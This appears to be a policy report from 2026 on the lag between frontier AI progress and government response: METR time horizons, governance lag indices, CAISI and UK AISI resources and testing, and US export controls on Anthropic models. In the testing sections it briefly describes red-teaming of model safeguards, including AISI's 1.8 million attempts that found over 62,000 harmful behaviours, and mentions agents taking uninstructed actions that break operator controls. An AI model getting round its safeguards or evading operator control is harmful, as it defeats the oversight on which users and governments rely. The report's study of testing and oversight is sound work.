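The most common measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, record how long each task takes, and then test AI models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model itself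 may finish in minutes.

METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more and longer tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table applies each doubling time to the same five lags, counted from the release of ChatGPT.

| Measure | Lag in days | Doublings at 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
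|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures take effect | 258 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | 610 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| EU model duties begin | 976 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | 1,128 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| EU can fine model providers | 1,341 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 15.1 |

The lag before the EU's model duties thus spans five to 11 doublings of the time horizon, a 32-fold to roughly 2,000-fold increase.

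METR measured models from both ends of this interval, which allows a direct check. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT and about three hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released days after the EU duties began. That is a 360-fold increase, or about eight and a half doublings. Starting from 30 seconds, a doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of only about 16 minutes by August 2025, and one of 89 days predicts nearly 17 hours. The 131-day figure predicts about an hour and a half, which is low but much closer.

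Eight and a half doublings is probably the best estimate for the EU case. The 131-day trend is the best of the three trends for lags that began around 2023. METR's confidence interval for that trend is 107 to 161 days, which allows for six to nine doublings.

The 89-day figure fits more recent lags better. Lee reports a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is two doublings from GPT-5 in about six months. At that pace, the year between the start of the EU's model duties and the start of its power to fine covered about four more doublings. But the evidence for this pace is thin. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and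 colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Many objections to the horizons themselves matter less for a count of doublings. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR's human comparison group came from a small, biased sample. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this criticism by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For the EU case, changing the 131-day doubling time by 10% gives between 6.8 and 8.3 doublings. ErnestScribbler could not test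 whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates the real horizon at an 80% success rate at around nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while projections from the benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If that ratio had stayed constant, it would not affect n, which depends only on growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If slower growth is typical of real work, lags measured in doublings are shorter than those in the table.

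Other evidence suggests faster growth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If other developers sped up as much, a one-year transition period would cover nearly two years of progress at the old rate. The estimate uses Anthropic's own index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, rather than time horizons. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

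A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and progress does not make every rule obsolete. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally well to models with 30-second and 12-hour horizons. A rule becomes outdated much faster if it names a particular capability, or a test that the best models now pass easily. Doublings are a reasonable unit for rules of that sort, but they are of little use for the EU's postponed duties on high-risk uses, many of which involve fairly simple software.

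### Published lag indices

Failure First applied its four dates to 90 events between 2013 and early 2026 and published the results as a Governance Lag Index. Only nine had reached enforcement, and their median lag was 2,032 days, or about five and a half years. The shortest lag, 65 days, ran from a Waymo car's near miss with a school bus to a recall through the US road safety regulator. The longest, 3,008 days, was for racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

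The project's analysis has no named author, and nine cases are too few to support a general figure. It is also unclear whether the median is too high or too low. It may understate the typical lag because it leaves out the 81 events with no enforcement date, some of which have gone years without one. Only a tenth of the events have an enforcement date, so the median for the whole set cannot be known yet. However, the 90 events include many attacks on robots that researchers demonstrated only in a laboratory or simulation. A government might reasonably decide that some of these need no specific law, but the index counts them as failures to govern.

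Failure First compares its median with the 12 to 36 months that aviation authorities typically take to approve a new type of aircraft, and concludes that AI governance is unusually slow. But the aviation figure covers only the time an existing regulator needs to apply existing rules, while the AI figure includes the time it takes to create the rules. A fairer comparison would be with the time governments took to set up aviation regulation after the first crashes.

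The Waymo case is more informative than the median. The regulator acted in 65 days because there was a specific incident, the press was paying attention, and it already had authority over cars. China's early start had a similar cause. Both cases suggest that the powers a government holds before a problem appears matter more than how fast it drafts rules afterwards, though two cases are not enough to prove this.

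Liu divides the lag differently, into three parts. Observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where a technology is in use and what it is changing. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag is the delay before help reaches the people who lose out. Liu adds that each should come with a measure of coverage, since a regulator may miss most cases yet respond promptly to the few it sees. Measuring coverage would usefully correct any index that counts only days, but Liu collects no data for the proposed measures.

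### The years that standards take

Many AI rules set goals for companies and leave the technical details to standards bodies, which add their own delay. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, calls this a separate pacing problem. It cites Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, who said that the international standard on AI risk management had taken four to five years to develop and that this was far too long. Standards bodies did most of that work before 2023, so METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days applies, which gives seven to nine doublings.

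A late standard can also delay a law. The EU's high-risk duties rely on technical standards to show companies how to comply, and those standards were not ready. The amendment's recitals, in the text from the Council of the EU, list this delay among the reasons for the change. Lawmakers postponed the duties rather than enforce them before companies knew how to comply. The amended *Article 113* sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

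### How the choice of dates misleads

ChatGPT is a convenient starting point but not the only reasonable one. OpenAI described GPT-3, an earlier model in the same line, in a May 2020 paper that already discussed misuse for misinformation and phishing. Counting from that paper gives a lag of 62 months to the EU's model duties, almost twice the lag from ChatGPT. If the serious risks are thought to have begun with GPT-4, in March 2023, the lag is 29 months. Reporting only one start date therefore in effect decides the result. The GPT-3 date suits the question of when experts could have warned governments, and the later dates suit the question of when a typical minister could have been expected to listen.

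End dates mislead more predictably. They tend to be too early, because governments publish many more texts than they enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. If the first official document set the end date, nearly all these governments would count as having responded.

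Some proposed rules never become law. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* lists the bill among five early movers, alongside measures already in force, but records separately whether each has become law.

Even an enforced rule may fit the risk poorly. In four of Failure First's 90 events, the lag was negative because guidance existed before anyone had documented the attack. In each case the guidance was a general framework written without that attack in mind. The 2021 AI Act proposal, as Verfassungsblog describes it, is a larger example of the same problem. The Commission published it 19 months before ChatGPT's release, but it had no category for ChatGPT's underlying model.

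China's measures came much faster, but how well they fit depends on the risk. They govern generative AI services offered to the public in China and focus heavily on the content those services produce. They do not apply to models that a company builds but does not offer to the public, so they give little protection against theft of a dangerous model or its misuse inside the company. Eight and a half months was a timely response for a government mainly worried about what chatbots tell its citizens, but the same rule would barely count as a response for one worried about loss of control over frontier AI.

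*The 30-Day problem*, a short essay by Enow, a public policy student, argues more directly for slowness. It oversimplifies in claiming that the EU's long deliberations produced protections on bias, transparency and accountability that China's speed did not, because China also tells providers in its measures to prevent discrimination and improve transparency. The essay is also mostly about how fast governments adopt AI, rather than how fast they regulate it. Its argument that independent scrutiny can reveal mistakes before a government acts on them is stronger.

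Verfassungsblog's essay argues that the EU should move faster but acknowledges that speed has a drawback. It supports letting the Commission change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, which avoids a full new law. The Commission would decide without active approval from Parliament or the member states, although either could object or revoke the power. This could shorten the lag for uses that resemble those already on the list. It would not have helped with general-purpose models in 2022, because the draft law had no list to which they could be added.

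## Public records of testing institutes and coordination between agencies

Legislatures took years to respond to ChatGPT, but a testing office can examine a new model without waiting for legislation. Whether it keeps up depends on its money and staff, the access developers give it, and what other officials do with its findings. Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a developer to do anything, so if one achieves more than the other, the reason is probably something other than legal power.

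### Money, staff and leadership

Reports in 2026 put CAISI's yearly funding at either $10 million or $15 million, and both figures are defensible. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Washington think tank IFP. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. The appropriation plus half the loan makes $15 million. The lower figure comes from the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and is probably the better one for late 2026 because the article was published in November, after the loan period had ended.

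Two comparisons with AISI also give different ratios, because they start from different figures for CAISI's funding. The Associated Press starts from $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* starts from $15 million and gives AISI almost six times as much. Both imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

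IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it in July 2025. IFP counted the staff needed for each task, at about $350,000 a year per technical employee including overheads, and added the cost of contractors and computing. It estimated that the full set of tasks would cost $84 million a year, and a minimal version $26 million. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but it prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that are much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. At IFP's price per employee, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

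IFP wants a larger CAISI, which may have inflated its estimate. But the estimate also assumes that a set of tests, once built, will last for many years without major updates, which lowers it. If government tests stop being useful as quickly as METR's did, even $84 million may be too little.

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science department it belonged to at the time. Transformer puts AISI's total staff at more than three times CAISI's. CAISI seems to have skilled staff but too few of them. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people rate its technical staff among the best in Washington.

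CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over but resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

AISI has had disruptions of its own. An interim director, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took charge in September 2025. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* recounts that Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved AISI into the Prime Minister's office. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. But the move brings AISI closer to the Prime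 Minister, who is best placed to make other departments act on its findings.

### How a testing agreement works

In May 2026, CAISI added three agreements to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. DSIT reports that AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers. Details vary, but a test under such an agreement goes roughly as follows.

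1. The developer signs a voluntary agreement, which may cover joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks as well as access to models.
2. Before a release, the developer gives the institute access to the new model, often in a version with weaker safeguards.
3. Testers set the model tasks that stand in for the danger, such as breaking into a simulated network. They try several set-ups, since a model's performance depends on the tools and software around it, and they read long records of its reasoning to check that it did not succeed by a trick.
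4. Testers also attack the safeguards that the public version will have, to see whether users could get round them.
5. The institute tells the developer what it found. CAISI's newer agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where testers can use secret information.
6. The developer decides whether to fix the flaws, delay the model or release it as it is.
7. The institute or the developer may publish the results, but the voluntary arrangement leaves them free not to.

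The assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the third step. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in July 2026 and described the work in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them completed six or seven attempts in ten. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

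Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers then put models on a common scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score was more uncertain than other models' scores because it was based only on the browser test.

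The institutes published these results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and four days before the planned release of its weights, the files that let anyone run it. For GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June, CAISI (2026) finished its assessment in 22 days and published a summary after 31. Even at METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days, 31 days is about a third of a doubling, compared with about eight and a half doublings for the EU's model duties. Testing institutes can therefore assess models almost as fast as companies release them. But the Kimi K3 assessment was quick partly because it was narrow, and neither institute could have stopped the release of the weights.

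Test methods may lag even when testers work quickly. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, for example to book a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Testers therefore have to examine every step, which takes more staff time as tasks get longer.

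### What the institutes publish

In June 2026, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says the halt was to last while officials implemented the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The White House had already made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

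The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also let the director of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity but argued that open findings help outside researchers as well as the companies.

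CAISI still published two assessments during the halt, a summary on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. The Associated Press nevertheless reported in November that the office had stopped publishing research. Both assessments concern Chinese models, so they would be consistent with that report if officials relaxed the halt for foreign models but not for American ones. No official has announced such a policy, however, and the focus on Chinese models may predate the halt, since the earlier evaluations that Budd cited also covered Chinese models, those of DeepSeek.

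CAISI has also continued to publish on methods. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives a person attempting a task. Such publications are useful to other testers, but they give the public no information about how dangerous any particular model is.

AISI reveals more about the models it tests, but often without naming them. When Raconteur reviewed its record around the start of 2026, AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combined results for 22 anonymous ones. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of those 22 models and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts, with every model failing at least once. Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents customers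 from using the results to choose a safer product.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by March. These counts are a poor way to compare the institutes because one model can go through several evaluations, so CAISI may not have covered more models.

Some published test results indicate how long governments have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI found the gap in cyber ability between open-weight models and the best closed ones had shrunk in 2026. CAISI judged the cyber ability of GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. A government that learned of a dangerous cyber ability by testing Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore have had about four months to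 prepare before anyone could download a comparable model. This estimate comes from one pair of models, and the gap in overall ability was closer to six months, measured from GPT-5.2's release in December 2025.

### What testing has changed

In a written answer of 27 March 2026, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan gave no total and did not describe any of the flaws. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

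The companies' own documents give some support to this. Developers publish a system card, or model card, with each major model, describing its abilities, testing and known dangers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

When a government tester reports a specific weakness to a developer, and the developer changes the model or its safeguards to fix it before release, the fix is evidence that the testing had an effect. An outsider with the details could check each of these steps, for example by trying the same attack on the released model.

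An unpublished test gives outsiders no such evidence. CAISI's total of 40 evaluations would be the same if it had found nothing, if developers had ignored serious warnings, or if they had fixed every flaw. The total shows that the office was active and had access, which matters for the question of timing, but not whether its work was useful. The system cards are good evidence that AISI's tests found real flaws, but much weaker evidence that CAISI's did not, because some of CAISI's findings may be classified or developers may have agreed not to mention them.

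Counting the flaws that developers fixed can overstate the effect of government testing. The developer's own staff or a private evaluator might have found the same flaw a week later. A fix may also block one way of exploiting a model and leave many others open. Every model in AISI's large study failed at least once, which suggests that this is common. An estimate of AISI's effect would need the number and severity of the flaws, the share that developers fixed, and the share that nobody else had found. Only fragments of this information are public so far.

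The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised a different objection in a parliamentary exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. She pointed out that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that many of those cases were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Dodds did not say whether AISI had tested the version that produced the images, so the case may not be a failure of testing. It does show the limit of a voluntary system, in which developers can decline a test or release a model despite the result.

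### Coordination between American agencies

CAISI's findings have little effect unless they reach officials who can use them. NIST says CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations and to develop methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Experts from some of those agencies take part in the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Pre-release testing was meant to give the government advance notice. According to IFP, the government was still largely unprepared for Mythos and GPT-5.5 in 2026, despite more than a year of warnings that such abilities were coming. The White House hurriedly set up another interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. CISA, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure and perhaps needed Mythos more urgently than any other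 agency, still had no access weeks after the model's release, though some of Anthropic's private partners did.

The June order seems to have added to the confusion about which agency does what. Some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. A national security memorandum published at about the same time left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

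There is a reasonable case for giving the NSA a larger role. It has specialised in cybersecurity for far longer than CAISI has existed, and a detailed public report on how a model breaks into a network could help criminals. But the order's classified process covers only models' cyber abilities, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, and secrecy keeps the results from most of the companies and researchers who might fix the weaknesses.

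By autumn, NIST, NSA and CISA had jointly produced *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives developers ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling, recovering from and reporting incidents. It covers cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls, during training, evaluation or use. Under the guidance, developers are to notify the government of such incidents but face no penalty if they do not.

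The agencies published this guidance in October, about four months after the June order, which is fast for joint work. Its effect depends on whether developers follow it, and it is too recent for there to be much evidence on that.

White House officials have since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that reporting directly to the president's staff could bring CAISI more influence and money. The British move in July raises both possibilities too, but AISI starts from a stronger position because it has a much larger budget and a record of findings that developers have publicly acknowledged.

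### Audits of the government's own programmes

The fullest check on the US government's AI plans is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The think tank compared each of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations, on subjects from model testing to electricity supply, with the public record up to 27 August 2026. It found that agencies had completed a public administrative output, such as a guidance document or a new programme, for seven recommendations. They had partly implemented 54 and were still working on nine. The public record contained too little information to verify the other 33.

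The Wilson Center concludes that agencies have made progress on most of the recommendations, which is true if partial implementation counts. Only 7% are complete, and only in the sense that an agency has produced the recommended output. Agencies did best when they only had to issue a document, and worse when a recommendation required construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

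Model testing was among the areas with more progress, since CAISI had published several evaluations. But the Wilson Center could not determine from public records how agencies use these evaluations when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate models for a government AI service called USAi, so its tests could influence buying decisions. A record of officials changing or cancelling a purchase because of a test would be much stronger evidence that they do.

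According to the Wilson Center, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases of AI. An agency that does not record what went wrong with one contract is likely to repeat the mistake, and other agencies cannot learn from it. This matters for frontier AI because purchasing is one of the few ways the federal government can set conditions for developers without a new law.

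There is less evidence on whether agencies follow OMB's rules for high-impact AI. Agencies classified about 12% of the uses they had reported by April 2026 as high-impact, but this figure doesn't show whether they applied the required safeguards. Because agencies classify their own systems, an auditor would have to sample systems both inside and outside the category and check whether the agency had assessed the risks before use. The best sign that the rules work would be a list of systems that agencies stopped using because they could not make them safe enough.

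Timeliness is also hard to judge. The Wilson Center recorded each recommendation's progress on a single date, which does not show how many steps came late. As IFP notes, the Action Plan only advises agencies, so an agency that does nothing breaks no legal duty.

### Two cross-country indices

Two assessments from 2026 compare many governments, using considerably different methods. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assesses how far governments protect people's rights as AI spreads. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assesses how well governments have prepared for the risks of the most capable systems.

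| | Global Index on Responsible AI | Frontier governance readiness assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 135 | 24 |
| Evidence up to | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| Structure | Five dimensions and 38 indicators | Six dimensions and 22 indicators |
| Sources | More than 68,000 data points from researchers in each region | Publicly available information |
| Form of result | A score out of 100 for each country | Strengths and gaps across the group, with no ranking |

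Of the 38 indicators in the Global Index, 17 concern government policies on AI. For these, the researchers recorded details such as whether a policy is legally binding and has a responsible body, a budget and monitoring. Another five indicators cover the work of civil society groups, and 15 cover background conditions. Under the last indicator, a country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government itself uses AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk.

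Of the 135 governments, 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was only about 35. Where a framework was active, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. The Global South was further behind on binding rules. Where an active framework covered a policy area, a binding instrument applied in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South.

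The EU AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition, partly because it applies in 27 countries. The growth in these protections is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a typical government acts.

The World Internet Conference assessment is more relevant to frontier AI. Most of the 24 countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, checking that companies comply, and accountability. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The same was true of controls on system deployment.

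Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote the assessment with World Internet Conference staff. One of the project's two leaders is at Cambridge, and its contributors include employees of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The assessment could be biased in favour of China, but it does not rank countries, which leaves less room for such bias.

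Both indices suggest, as the American audit does, that governments set up offices and publish principles more readily than they check what happens afterwards. But both indices depend heavily on public evidence, which favours governments that publish a lot. Classified tests by the NSA, or a flaw that a developer quietly fixed after a call from AISI, would leave few traces in either. Adams and colleagues also chose not to assess companies or individual AI systems, so a high score does not mean that frontier models are safer in that country.

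### Whether a small voluntary institute adapts faster

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that a small institute can change its methods as soon as the models change. It can replace an outdated test without a public consultation and hire specialists who would have little interest in writing regulations. Developers may also show more to a tester who cannot fine them. As evidence, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came seven days after the model's release, and developers have fixed flaws at AISI's prompting. The EU AI Office has much stronger powers, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, years after AISI began testing models.

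OpenAI has publicly asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, which suggests that at least one developer finds the tests useful. Companies may also prefer an office that has no power to stop them. The Wall Street Journal's reporting indicates that developers may fear delays if national security officials take over the testing, which would give them another reason to defend CAISI.

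The main criticism of voluntary institutes is that developers can refuse them access, and both developers and other officials can ignore their findings. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced their withdrawal in June, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision. The lack of fixed rules also causes problems for companies. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but objected that the British and American institutes use different standards.

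A government can easily alter an institute that is flexible enough to change quickly. The White House removed a director after four days and stopped CAISI's public assessments with an instruction from officials. A regulator with legal duties would have been harder to silence, although a legislature can still withhold its funding or postpone the rules it enforces, as the EU did for high-risk AI systems.

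AISI's record suggests that an institute can find flaws and get cooperative developers to fix them without legal powers. The most obvious explanations for its lead over CAISI are its larger budget and staff and its close links to the rest of the British government. With only two institutes to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. But AISI's successes all involve developers that agreed to a test and accepted the result, so they offer little guidance about cases where a developer refuses, which is when a regulator's powers would matter most.

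## Case reports of the US response to frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw two frontier models already on the market. CAISI has no power to do that, but its parent, the Commerce Department, also runs much of the US export-control system. The withdrawal came partway through a series of events that began with an announcement by Anthropic in April and led in August to a federal framework for reviewing models before release. The White House has kept the framework secret.

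| Date | Step | Trigger and speed | Who decided, and under what authority | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Restricted release of Mythos Preview | The model's skill at finding software flaws | Anthropic, by its own choice | About 50 organisations get access |
| 21 May | Signing of an AI order called off | Late objections from an adviser and executives; three hours' notice | President Trump, at his discretion | None |
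| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Mythos; 56 days after its announcement | Trump, through his power to direct agencies | None directly |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A report from Amazon; less than a day | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under export-control law | Anthropic withdraws both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Partial exemption for Mythos 5 | Talks with Anthropic; 14 days | Lutnick, under export-control law | Approved US organisations regain access |
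| 26 June | Gated release of GPT-5.6 | A government request; 12 days until approval for wide release | OpenAI, with no public legal order | Only selected partners get access |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | New safeguards and promises; 18 days | Lutnick, under export-control law | Fable 5 returns worldwide on 1 July |
| 3 August | Official confirms the framework is final | The June order's deadline; 62 days | Agencies led by the Treasury, NSA and CISA, under the June order | Not public |

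### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The first restriction in the sequence was Anthropic's own decision not to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their products before other models reached the same level.

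The government's first public response was the impromptu meeting with bank chief executives on the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the meeting for 7 April, when many of the executives were already in Washington.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them was the slow part of the work. On this estimate, governments had until some time between December 2026 and June 2027 to respond before the danger widened, and they could not leave the repairs until the end because repairs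 were slow.

The White House had planned a broader response for 21 May, when Trump was to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives. It called off the ceremony when some of them were already flying in. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that AI adviser David Sacks, Meta head Mark Zuckerberg and xAI head Elon Musk had all spoken with Trump since the previous night. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

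The draft required little of companies. Most of it told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, as the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Its review of new models was voluntary, with government access for up to 90 days before release. Sacks reportedly relayed the industry's fear that such a review would become a licensing requirement. Seventeen days before the export controls, Frazier and Rozenshtein answered that without an agreed procedure, officials would improvise one under pressure when a serious threat arrived, and would probably overreach.

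Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure for the most capable models:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how much ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
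3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the whole process could delay a public release by more than 30 days. Each step is voluntary for the developer, and the section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But this disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later.

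The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not define a covered frontier model. Agencies had until 1 August to fill in such details. If Trump had signed in May, the same 60-day timetable would have ended on 20 July, still well after Anthropic's next release. The cancelled ceremony therefore does not explain why the government had no framework in June.

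### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

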